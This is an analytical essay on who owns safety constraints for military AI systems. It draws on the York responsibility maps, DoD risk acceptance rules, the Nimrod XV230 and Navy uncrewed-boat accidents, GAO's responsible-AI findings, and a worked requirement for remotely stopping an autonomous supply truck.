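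Moral responsibility has a weaker and a stronger form. An outcome is attributable to someone who caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. That person is also accountable, and so open to blame, if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care people generally owe each other. In a later white paper, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues prefer answerability, which means only that it is fair to ask someone to justify what they did. Blame or praise then depends on the reasons they give. This suits safety work, which relies on people reporting their own mistakes.

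The senses depend on one another. In the York framework, people are liable or morally responsible only for things they helped to cause, and liability also requires a legal duty. Causation is not enough by itself, so an investigator who traces a collision to the contractor's training images has not yet shown that the contractor was at fault. A machine can be a cause and can have a task, but it cannot have duties or deserve blame. "The detector failed" may therefore be a true account of the accident, but investigators assessing liability or blame must also examine the people behind the detector.

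An owner has a role responsibility, and Porter and colleagues propose criteria for judging whether such a responsibility is reasonable to assign. It should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Authority, information and money make the duty achievable. The definition does not cover conflict, so it should be read together with that criterion. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose task of delivering on time conflicts with the duty to make the product acceptably safe. A programme manager who owns the 12-metre constraint faces much the same conflict whenever a fix would delay fielding.

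### Mapping who is responsible for what

The York researchers turn these distinctions into diagrams. Each diagram combines statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and each kind has its own symbol. An occurrence is a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. An asterisk marks any decision, action or omission that an AI system produced. Labelled arrows show in what sense the actor is responsible. Ryan and colleagues add symbols for resources such as databases and warnings, and arrows to show who uses them and who is subordinate to whom.

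Analysts first map the roles and tasks as planned. They then draw a second version by attaching guidewords such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient" to the tasks and resources, asking what would follow, and relabelling the arrows. The arrow for a person's task may be relabelled as moral answerability or legal liability, but the arrow for an AI system's task can only be relabelled as causal responsibility. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) also draws on earlier work that looked for unassigned, duplicated or uncommunicated duties.

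For the supply vehicle, part of the map might read as follows:

| Actor | Planned task | What went wrong | Responsibility after a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's data team | Collect images of people in depots | Insufficient: nobody crouching | Causal; answerable if the team could have foreseen the gap |
| Person-detector | Report people in the path* | Missing | Causal only |
| Using command | Choose where the trucks work | Not communicated: moved them to a busier depot | Causal; answerable for not telling the programme office |
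| Operator | Withdraw a truck that misbehaves | Late | Answerable only if the operator could have known and had time to act |
| No one | Compare each new depot with the training images | Unassigned | Nobody had this duty |

The last row is the most useful, because a chart that starts from people and lists their jobs would probably omit it. Project managers often use such charts to show who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. Ryan and colleagues consider these charts adequate for broad tasks such as preparing a safety case, but too coarse for the long supply chain behind a learned component or for questions of liability.

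There is little evidence that the maps prevent accidents. The white paper applies them to a fatal car crash and to a tool that predicts complications of diabetes. The crash map was based on the official accident report, so the example shows that the notation can record known failures but not that it would have revealed them beforehand. In the diabetes example, the analysts did try to anticipate problems, and they added tasks to deal with patient records that were less complete for people in deprived areas. They chose both examples themselves, and neither was military.

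### Many hands and the blamed operator

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Learned systems make it worse because data suppliers, labellers and the makers of training software also contribute.

Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an invented accident at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is on a collision course, but the connection fails before they can steer the ship away. The ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system. Rain and a crust of salt have degraded the camera images, so the system cannot classify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The owner may have neglected the cameras, the manufacturer judged the system safe to install, and the communications provider lost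 the link. The failure to steer is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no control, but the operator might still have to explain why they raised no alarm. A lawyer might well pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because a fault there is much easier to prove than a fault in the learned software.

Blame often falls on the person nearest the machine. Researchers call that person a "liability sink" in law and a "moral crumple zone" in ethics, after the part of a car that absorbs an impact. Ryan and colleagues mapped one such case, in which an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded her previous path each time, so its warning came too late. The car had limited braking of its own and relied on a safety driver, who was distracted. Uber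 had not monitored its drivers' attention. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party to face criminal liability.

Porter and colleagues accept that the driver acted negligently, but object to how much of the blame she carried alone. She had a duty and a brake pedal, but she didn't have the warning she needed or any say over the design. The supply vehicle's operator, who reacts too slowly to enforce the 12-metre limit, would be in a similar position. Listing the operator as the constraint's owner would mainly decide in advance whom to blame.

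### Who may accept risk in the United States

American rules are most precise about the power to accept risk. Under the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, the lead systems engineer must document that the right official has accepted each known risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. When several services share a programme, those officials come from the lead service.

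| Risk | Who accepts it under the 2020 instruction | Must the user's representative agree? | Apparent position after the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The service's chief acquisition official | Yes | No announced change |
| Serious | A program executive officer or equivalent | Yes | The portfolio acquisition executive |
| Medium or low | The programme manager | No | The programme manager, who answers to the portfolio executive |

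The level of risk depends partly on the probability of an accident, which is hard to estimate for a learned detector. Under MIL-STD-882E, if an engineer lowers the estimate for a fatal accident from "remote" to "improbable", the user loses the right to refuse the risk, and the decision to accept it moves from a senior executive to the programme manager, the official with the most to lose from a delay.

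A U.S. Air Force briefing (2015) specified that, for high risks, the user's representative had to match the acquisition executive in rank. If the two did not agree to accept the risk, the system was not to be used until the risk fell or operational commanders accepted it themselves. That power matters in wartime, when a commander short of ammunition may accept more risk than usual.

After a system is fielded, accident reports or user complaints may show that a risk is higher than anyone thought, and the revised risk then needs a new acceptance. One system may need several acceptances, each recorded in the hazard tracking system, according to the extracts from the standard in AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*. The programme office keeps that record throughout the system's life. AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life-Cycle Risk* quotes the standard as requiring the office to consider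 changes in users, missions, software and accident data, and requiring procedures that make its risk staff aware of them, for example through configuration control, the process that approves changes to a design. Configuration control would catch a retrained detector but could easily miss the supply vehicle's move to a busier depot, since no part of the truck has changed.

The programme office therefore comes closest to owning the 12-metre constraint after fielding. It has a duty to track the hazard and some authority over the design. However, it relies on the using command's reports for information, and its funding comes from a sustainment budget that it may not control.

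### What the 2025 reorganisation did to these officials

In November 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he objected to the old offices partly because they spread responsibility across too many people. The new executives would have authority over their programmes from start to finish. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes Hegseth describing each as the "single accountable official".

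The announcements cover buying authority but do not directly address safety risk. The U.S. Air Force's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) tells staff to read the old title in the service's process guide as the new one until policy is updated. It delegates most programme decisions to the new executives, except on some of the largest and most sensitive programmes, but does not mention accepting hazards. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster* gave a general assurance that "All acquisition authorities will remain intact." The natural reading is that the authority to accept serious risks passed to the portfolio executives with the rest of the old job, and that the authority to accept high risks stayed where it was.

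The larger change is that the Department of War's strategy also gives those executives direct authority over testing and systems engineering staff, and lets them and their programme managers trade requirements away within set thresholds. They can take bigger trades to a new Capability Trade Council. If the services hand over these powers in full, which GAO's auditors had reason to doubt, one executive could relax the supply vehicle's stopping distance, supervise the people who test the vehicle, accept a serious risk that results and decide whether to pay for a fix. The user's representative would remain as a check, but only on serious and high risks.

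The U.S. Navy presents its own version as the end of "fragmented accountability", which is a fair description of the aim. But the strategy lists authority, responsibility, accountability, flexibility, incentives and resources as what acquisition staff need, and leaves out information. A portfolio executive with dozens of programmes will know less about any one detector than the programme manager does. Boundaries between portfolios are also a problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Introduce First Acquisition Portfolios in Reform Push* reports that Major General Stephen Purdy, the Space Force's acting acquisition executive, warned of new "seams".

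### Nimrod XV230

A British accident shows how a constraint can fail even with a named official in charge. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a crewed surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had most probably escaped and ignited against a very hot air duct. The design had allowed fuel to reach the duct, partly because of modifications made years apart.

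Stated as a behavioural constraint, the missing rule is that fuel must never be able to reach a surface hot enough to light it. The Ministry of Defence had a process that should have found it. Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. BAE Systems, the contractor, did most of the analysis. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work and closed the remaining hazards, and the defence company QinetiQ served as independent adviser.

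Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not told its customer the scale of this when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read the reports properly. The project team left much of the job to a relatively junior member without adequate supervision, then classified the fire hazard as "tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

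The case suggests that naming an owner is not enough. The leader of the project team had both the duty and the formal authority to keep the aircraft airworthy. However, he lacked an accurate picture of the hazards, and the people who should have given him one each relied on somebody else's check. Haddon-Cave also criticised years of cuts and reorganisation in the ministry for drawing attention away from safety. But a shortage of money cannot explain why the team failed to fix this fault, since it had already recorded the hazard as tolerable and had no reason to ask for a repair.

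An owner's duty to act has to include a duty to look for information rather than wait for it to arrive. BAE Systems had a commercial interest in finishing the work, and a project leader who asked for the list of open hazards would have learned more than one who accepted a presentation.

### The Navy's uncrewed boats

Nimrod had one manufacturer at the centre of its safety case. In 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats whose hulls and autonomy software came from different companies. BlackSea Technologies built the boats, called Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, and L3Harris and Anduril each supplied software to run them. The tests were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of drones quickly.

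In June, support vessels were towing several of the boats out of a Californian harbour. The rule was to keep the autonomy software off until they were well out to sea. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in the extract published as Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), reports that it came on early in a boat running L3Harris's system. The software was constrained to keep 80 metres from every other object, and the nearest object was the vessel towing the boat. The boat sped away, swerved across the vessel's bow and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back towards him, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his own vessel between them.

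Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept autonomy off. L3Harris responded that the operator was not its employee. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the boat had received an "inadvertent command" and that the activity had stopped immediately for a safety review.

A month later, in a separate test, one uncrewed boat stalled and another struck its side and vaulted over the deck. BlackSea built one of the boats and its rival Saronic built the other. Reuters, which first reported the collision in August 2025, attributed both incidents to software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. Reuters based that explanation on one anonymous source. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and Reuters did not establish whose software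 was running the boats that collided.

The towing accident is the better test of the definition because the constraint was clear. The boat was not supposed to operate autonomously under tow. The captain had strong reason to enforce this and could see the boat breaking it, but could not take control. The dock operator could disable the lock and apparently did not know they had done so. L3Harris could change its software but not how another organisation towed the boats. Authority was also divided within the government. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, had bought technology for the tests, while a Navy programme office described itself as the acquisition authority for maintaining and modernising such boats.

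Afterwards, the boats received a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their operating mode, and rival companies were to share safety lessons. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. So someone had the authority and the money to act. It is not public whether any one role had been required to enforce the towing rule beforehand. The 80-metre rule and the towing rule were each sensible in their own setting, but together they created the danger. A company that owned only its software, or only its hull, could have met its obligations and left that combination to someone else.

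### One owner or several

Divided ownership has advantages. One organisation already knows the training images and another knows the depots, and a second organisation may notice what the first has missed. But both cases count against relying on the second to do so. With the Nimrod, having several checkers made each less careful, and with the boats, the hazard fell in a gap between the parties' responsibilities.

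A single owner can fail too. If one portfolio executive owns every constraint in dozens of programmes, the duty is no longer achievable by the York criteria, and the executive becomes a liability sink like the safety driver. Ownership makes more sense at the lowest level that has all the elements, which for the supply vehicle is usually the programme manager. Parts of the constraint can have their own owners, such as one engineer at the contractor for the detector's 0.3 seconds and another for the brakes' 0.2, provided that one person answers for the total. The power to stop the truck should be spread much more widely, perhaps to any soldier in the depot, but only the programme manager has the duty to find out why a soldier needed to use it.

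Defence officials would first object that whoever owns a constraint has an interest in test results showing that the truck meets it. A manager who owned the 12-metre limit and also ran the tests could choose easy routes, dry days and upright dummies without consciously intending to deceive. Independent operational testing exists to guard against this temptation, and giving a constraint a single owner seems to remove that independence.

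The definition gives the owner a right to the test results and a duty to act on them, but no control over the test, so verification can stay with someone else. Thompson's remedies for the problem of many hands, as Ryan and colleagues summarise them, include separate oversight bodies and giving conflicting duties to different entities. On this view the testers also own a duty to report whether the truck breaks its constraint, and they need their own authority, information and money to do so.

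This answers the objection in principle, but American practice only partly fits it. The programme office writes the master test plan and usually pays for the trial. The November 2025 strategy puts testing staff under the portfolio executive, in a passage that doesn't distinguish between developmental and operational testers. Formal independence is also a weak protection, as QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod safety case showed. An independent tester of the supply vehicle would need the money to add crouching dummies to the trial if the programme manager had left them out of the plan. The tester would also need the authority to send the results to the official accepting the risk without asking the manager first.

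## Turning responsible-AI principles into requirements

Contractors, testers and maintainers take most of their work from requirements. The department's five ethical principles are not requirements, so they affect the supply vehicle only if someone converts them. If the vehicle's specification already mentioned crouching people, for example, an independent tester would not have to argue for testing with crouching dummies.

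### The central argument

The argument assumes that people who design, test and maintain a military system work to its requirements, and that a principle missing from those requirements gets no test, budget or acceptance decision. If both assumptions are true, no one is required to act on the principle, however many people agree with it.

A responsible-AI principle can go unmet even though nobody rejects it. "Governable", for example, means among other things that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Suppose the Army's specification doesn't require a way to stop the truck from a distance. The contractor's engineers may think a remote stop is a good idea, but it needs radios, handsets and a separate brake circuit, which their employer didn't include in the contract price. The developmental testers compare the truck with its specification and find nothing missing. The programme manager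 signs for the risks in the hazard record, which includes the missing stop control only if an analyst thought of it. After fielding, the maintainers repair only the equipment the truck already has.

Officials' behaviour outside engineering also supports the first premise. In a 2026 report on how agencies buy AI, GAO described a repository where the White House budget office wanted agencies to share what they had learned. Officials at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons because their own policies did not require them to collect any. The uncollected lessons could include contract terms on data rights and testing, which a programme office needs when it writes requirements for a learned detector.

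The argument is about what people are required to do, though good engineers often do more. A contractor's data team might add pictures of crouching people on its own initiative. Another team might not, and unpaid extra work is easy to cut when a schedule slips.

### Two ways around a missing requirement

The second premise is too strong for principles about physical harm, because hazard analysis can bring the same concerns into the specification. American programmes follow MIL-STD-882E regardless of the ethical principles. The 12-metre constraint came from a hazard rather than from the word "reliable", and the same analysis would probably lead to some kind of stop control.

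That route does not cover everything. The standard deals with accidents, meaning death, injury and damage, and since 2023 with civilian harm. The "traceable" principle requires that experts can audit how developers made a system, but a training set that nobody can audit does not count as an accident under the standard. Software that ranks intelligence reports controls no hardware, so a programme might conclude that it has little safety impact and needs little analysis. A contractor also only has to do the hazard analysis that its contract requires.

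Hazard analysis also protects people mainly by producing requirements. Recording that the truck cannot stop for a crouching mechanic does not protect the mechanic until someone fences the lane, lowers the speed cap or writes a limit that the contractor must meet. The Nimrod project team had recorded the fire hazard, but the aircraft kept flying without modification. So the objection weakens the second premise but supports the first.

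A principle needs a contract requirement even though the department tells its operational testers to assess AI systems against the ethical principles. A tester could report that soldiers had no means of stopping the truck, and the officials who decide on fielding would read the report. But the contractor would have met its contract, so the government would have to pay to change a finished design at the point when everyone most wants to field it. Without a threshold, the tester and the programme manager could also disagree in good faith about whether a truck that takes 40 metres to stop is governable.

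Both objections narrow the argument. If no requirement includes a principle, a system's failure to meet it may still appear in the hazard record or be criticised in a test report, but nobody has to correct the failure.

### The official route from principle to requirement

The Department of Defense (2021) set out six tenets for putting its responsible-AI principles into practice in a memorandum that the deputy secretary signed on 26 May. They cover governance, soldiers' trust in the systems they use, the life cycle of AI products, requirements validation, cooperation with outsiders and allies, and the workforce. The tenet on requirements validation calls for the department to build Responsible AI into all applicable AI requirements, including the joint performance requirements that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves. The council consists of senior officers from the services,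 led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Programme offices did not follow that tenet everywhere, so the problem described in the central argument remains unsolved. The memorandum went to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors, several levels above the people who write specifications. Its tenet on requirements was also not mandatory. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review of Responsible AI, said "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", and contrasted it with a department instruction, such as the one that governs engineering.

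The wording of the principles was another obstacle. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the principles as insufficient for putting responsible AI into practice from development through acquisition to operations. It treats standard definitions as a foundational task. If two programme offices define "governable" differently, a contractor can satisfy both and deliver a remote stop to only one.

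In June 2022 the department followed the tenets with the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, a plan with 64 lines of effort. According to GAO, these were meant to develop the tools, processes and resources for building the principles into each stage of a system's life. The services and agencies had to do most of this work with their own people and money. Naming Responsible AI leads was one of the first lines of effort they completed. Under the definition of ownership used here, a lead has a duty and perhaps information, but has authority and money only if the service provides them.

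In a July 2022 information sheet, the CDAO (2022) wrote that Responsible AI should be treated "just like performance, reliability, and safety requirements". Experts in ethics and testing were scarce, so the office planned frameworks that would let ordinary staff draft evaluation plans for the experts to correct.

The main product was CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), which describes itself as a key deliverable of the Pathway. It takes a project through six activities, from setting foundations to continuous monitoring. It centres on "statements of concern", short factual statements about a risk, or sometimes an opportunity, that the team tracks through the life cycle. For the supply vehicle, one might read: "The detector may miss crouching people because most of the training images show people standing." The team estimates the impact and likelihood, sets a priority and proposes mitigations,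 such as new images or a lower speed cap.

CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* also describes how to write requirements. The team first writes them in operational terms, covering all the situations it expects, then translates each into functional requirements and finally into technical ones. This is sound advice, and close to what a systems engineer would do anyway. In later steps, CDAO asks who will monitor each issue and how those responsibilities will change as the product develops. At the assessment stage, it asks whether every requirement and statement of concern has a means of assessment and benchmarks for success and failure.

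The weak point is the order of the steps. The team defines its requirements, studies the risks, and then writes the statements of concern. It next plans how the design could reduce those concerns, but no step in this part of the toolkit requires the team to return to the specification and add a requirement. A careful team would do so anyway, but a hurried one could finish with a specification that the contractor must meet and a separate list of concerns, including the sentence about crouching people, that the contractor may never see.

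The toolkit also has a very wide scope. It covers risks to society, the environment, political and economic structures and other nations, as well as indirect effects and uses the developers never intended. Considering unintended uses is helpful for the supply vehicle, since it might lead someone to ask what happens if the trucks move to a busier depot. But a list this broad can run to dozens of entries, and a programme office can turn only some of them into requirements. The STPA Handbook keeps the number of hazards to about ten for a similar practical reason.

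### The end of the old joint requirements process

The 2021 tenet depended on the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which lost most of its role in approving requirements in August 2025. Since 2003 the services had submitted capability documents through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. Joint Staff officials sorted the documents by how much they affected multiple services, and the council or its subordinate boards validated the important ones. Critics inside and outside the Pentagon had complained for years that the process took too long and changed little.

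A memorandum of 20 August 2025 ended the process. The council was to stop validating the services' own requirements documents as far as the law allowed, and instead rank the most important joint operational problems each year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board would match funding to those problems, and another new body would involve industry early in experimenting with solutions. The services would review their own requirements processes. In January 2026, the Joint Forces Requirement Process formally replaced the old process for joint needs.

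The change removed the only point at which a central official could have sent a document back for lacking a Responsible AI requirement, such as one about stopping the system. The loss may be smaller than it appears, because an unarmed Army truck might never have reached the council even under the old system, and a central check is useful only if the people doing it know what to look for. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), Joint Staff officials told GAO that they had difficulty coordinating work under the 2022 Pathway.

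The change also helps the Army, which can now approve the truck's requirements without waiting for the other services. It can therefore add a stop control quickly if soldiers ask for one, though it can also drop one just as quickly. The tenet still calls for Responsible AI in joint requirements, but each service now decides whether most of its AI systems have any Responsible AI requirements.

### What the January 2026 strategy changed

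Until January 2026, Responsible AI meant designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with the ethical principles, so that people could trust the systems. That month Secretary Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which called for faster adoption and an "AI first" fighting force. As GAO summarises it, the strategy tied Responsible AI to using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could interfere with lawful military uses. It also made a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it.

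A usage policy sets out what a supplier allows its customers to do with a model, and such policies have since caused disputes between the department and AI companies. A behavioural constraint, by contrast, comes from the government's own safety analysis. The new meaning of Responsible AI does not affect the supply vehicle's 12-metre limit, because no supplier imposed the limit and protecting mechanics from being run over does not prevent any lawful military application.

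A department that wants models without suppliers' restrictions needs better requirements of its own, because its programme offices will get only the limits they ask for. A supplier's restrictions might by chance have covered a limit that a programme office forgot to specify.

The strategy did not repeal the ethical principles. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements them. But Hegseth also directed the CDAO to ensure that "all existing AI policy guidance" matched the new strategy, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. That order could apply to the Pathway and the toolkit. A programme manager who cited them against a rushed schedule would have a weaker case than a year earlier.

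The department can make people act on a value when its leaders want it to, as its treatment of objectivity shows. In a single memorandum, Hegseth made objectivity a procurement criterion and gave the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for it. Dalton, a critic quoted by the R Street Institute, called the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem, and that may well be right. By contrast, the older principle "governable" had been department policy for nearly six years without a general threshold.

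### What GAO found in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on whether programmes made the conversion comes from GAO's October 2026 report. The auditors surveyed ten components of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the special operations and cyber commands. Each answered about one AI use case. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025 and gives these results:

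| Subject of the question | Answers about the ten use cases |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four respondents reported none |
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine components had established them or begun to |
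| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven components had taken steps |

The first and fourth rows fit the central argument. Nearly every component had at least started to create an oversight body, but four of the ten projects had no requirement that matched the tenets. A service can set up a committee without changing any programme's contract or schedule, but adding a requirement costs a particular programme money. Each service could therefore report progress on governance while a project team kept building to a specification that did not include the tenets.

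The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are also a concern. Monitoring needs data links, storage and staff, all of which someone has to specify and pay for. An official close enough to a project to answer for it should know whether anyone has done so. If nobody has, the owner of a constraint would have to rely on users to notice and report faults.

Some of the written answers point to specific gaps in requirements. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps response noted that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so a team writing a classified specification would have to work without them. An Air Force response complained that industry partners disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Contracts need to address this second gap. If the government wants to know what the supply vehicle's training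 images contain, the contract has to list the image records as a deliverable. If the government asks for them later, it will usually have to pay again, and the contractor may refuse.

GAO warned that these findings do not generalise, and the ten cases are under 3% of the 378 that the department had reported. The answers came from officials describing their own projects. Some projects were at an early stage, as Czyz told NPR, so a missing requirement may not have been written yet. A respondent might also have answered "none" about a system with strict safety requirements that its engineers never linked to the tenets, while a loosely worded requirement could have counted as a match. The totals do not show that any of the ten systems is dangerous.

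The survey also cannot measure the effect of the 2026 strategy, because it closed about five months before Hegseth issued the strategy and six days before the memorandum on joint requirements. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the survey answers describe practice under the old arrangements. If four in ten projects lacked matching requirements when Responsible AI still meant the principles, the new definition did not cause that gap. It is unknown whether the gap has widened since.

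GAO found that the central organisation had done just as poorly. The Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent forum where staff from across the department were supposed to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that period, officials from four components ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with, and the Air Force had trouble getting other components' practices while it built its own governance. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, so stopping the meetings broke no rule.

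Staffing was thin too. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In April 2026, almost four years after the department adopted the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were still unfinished.

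GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. On 22 October, eight days after publication, a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that the department had not yet carried them out. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to implement earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. Those earlier recommendations remained open in May 2026.

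Both new recommendations are sensible, but neither would turn a tenet into a requirement. The Army's programme office writes the supply vehicle's specification, so the specification could stay the same even if the division were fully staffed and the council met every month. The recommendations would help mainly by giving that office someone to ask about the guidance. Officials in the survey asked for more access to people who know it.

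### Making "governable" checkable

Turning a principle into requirements takes a good deal of engineering, even for a simple machine. The supply truck's 12-metre constraint already covers one half of "governable", avoiding unintended harm, for people in the truck's path. The truck still needs a requirement for the other half, a way to switch it off if it misbehaves.

The toolkit's sequence is a reasonable place to start. The operational requirement is that anyone working in the depot must be able to stop a truck that is behaving dangerously. The functional requirement is that the truck must accept a stop order from a handset, brake to a halt and stay there, even if its own software has failed. The technical requirement must then specify how far the truck may travel after someone presses the button.

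Suppose the handsets send their orders through a transmitter in the depot, and the brakes engage half a second after someone presses a button. A truck travelling at 8 metres per second then stops in 12 metres, the same distance as for a person the detector has reported. Radio links can fail, though, so this distance alone doesn't settle the threshold. A stop order is not much use if it works only when everything else does. The Navy captain whose vessel capsized in 2025 needed to stop the uncrewed boat just when control had gone wrong.

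The usual solution is for the transmitter to send a regular signal and for the truck to stop by itself when the signal disappears. The designers must choose how long the truck waits before it decides that the link has gone. Call this waiting time *T*, and allow another 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take hold. In the worst case, the link fails just as someone presses the button, and the truck travels

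*d* = *v*(*T* + 0.2) + *v*²/2*a*

before it stops. With a one-second wait at 8 metres per second, that is 9.6 metres plus 8, or 17.6 metres. To keep to 12 metres, the truck could wait only 0.3 seconds, and it would then stop whenever a metal trailer briefly blocked the signal. That is hazard H-3, a truck standing still with nothing in its way. Soldiers who have to restart a truck 20 times a day will look for a way to switch the feature off.

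Lowering the speed works better. At 6 metres per second with a one-second wait, the truck travels 7.2 metres before braking and 4.5 metres while braking, a total of 11.7 metres. So the choice is between slower trucks, more false stops, a better radio and a longer stopping distance, which nobody could have seen from the word "governable". The using command has to make this choice, since the result will affect its soldiers.

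If the using command accepts 6 metres per second inside depots, the requirement might read: "When a person presses a stop control, the truck shall stop within 12 metres, whether or not the radio link is working and whatever its other software is doing. It shall stay stopped until a person resets it at the truck." Four details make it checkable:

| Element | For the supply vehicle |
|---|---|
| Condition | Any speed up to 6 m/s, full load, dry level concrete, with the link working or cut, and the person-detector running, frozen or switched off |
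| Threshold | No more than 12 m from the truck's position when someone presses the control, then no movement until a reset at the truck |
| Test method | 300 stops on a closed track, 50 in each combination of link and detector, measured with the testers' own instruments; one failure fails the truck |
| Responsible role | The programme manager, who must investigate any failure in service and restrict the trucks until someone fixes it |

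Three hundred stops without a failure would give 95% confidence that the truck fails less than once in 100 attempts across that mixture of conditions. For any single combination, such as a cut link with a frozen detector, 50 stops without a failure would only show, at the same confidence level, that it fails less than about 6 times in 100. If that combination matters most, the programme should test it more often. The using command might also add tests on wet concrete and ice, with longer permitted stopping distances.

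Unlike the others, the last row of the table places a duty on a person, the programme manager. The contractor has no power over the programme manager, so this duty belongs in the programme's own plans rather than the contractor's specification. The plans should include money for the investigation and a rule that units report every failed stop. Without that row, the truck could pass its 300 stops, but nobody would be required to act if a stop failed two winters later.

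Among the other principles, "traceable" could become a list of records the contractor must hand over, including the sources of its training images. "Equitable" might become a limit on how much the detector's miss rate may vary with people's height, clothing or skin colour. "Responsible" is mostly about what people do, so a programme could meet it by naming roles and would gain little by adding it to the truck's specification. Each conversion leaves something out. For example, the stop requirement does not protect a mechanic 5 metres ahead, or one in a corner of the depot where nobody is watching.

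### The case against more requirements

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued that the risks to national security of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A similar argument applies to the supply vehicle. Until the truck arrives, soldiers drive the convoys, and in a war some of them die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten soldiers a year die in crewed convoys and that a stop control would save one life a year. Delaying the truck by six months to add the control would lead to five deaths, and the control would take five years in service to save as many lives. A careful programme manager would count the deaths during the delay as well as those the control would prevent.

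The strength of the objection depends on how much delay the requirement causes. The 300 stops would take about 30 hours at six minutes each. Adding the radio and the brake circuit to a design still on paper might take weeks, but adding them to finished trucks could take much longer. The objection is therefore strongest against requirements added late, which is a reason to write them early. The Navy's boats got their physical button only after one of them had capsized a vessel. A programme can also field the truck on time with a low speed cap and raise the cap when the stop control is ready.

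A written requirement is also easier to waive openly. If a commander needs ammunition badly enough to take trucks without a working remote stop, the programme manager can record the shortfall, estimate the risk and ask the right official to accept it. Without the requirement, the commander would get the same trucks without anyone having decided to accept the risk.

The more difficult objection is that a requirement can lock in the wrong measure. The 12-metre threshold assumes dry concrete, so a contractor short of money will buy tyres that grip well on dry concrete. Learned components make this problem worse. If the detector's requirement names a particular model of test dummy, the contractor can add pictures of that dummy to the training images, and the truck will then stop for dummies more reliably than for people. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers improve what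 the customer measures.

Numbers set early also often prove wrong. The Army's staff might write the truck's specification years before any soldier works beside one, and they could learn more from the first month in a real depot than from the whole analysis. Changing a contract takes time and money, so people tend to keep a number they know is wrong. This supports the argument for rapid prototyping, since a team that fields ten trucks and watches them before writing the requirement will probably write a better one.

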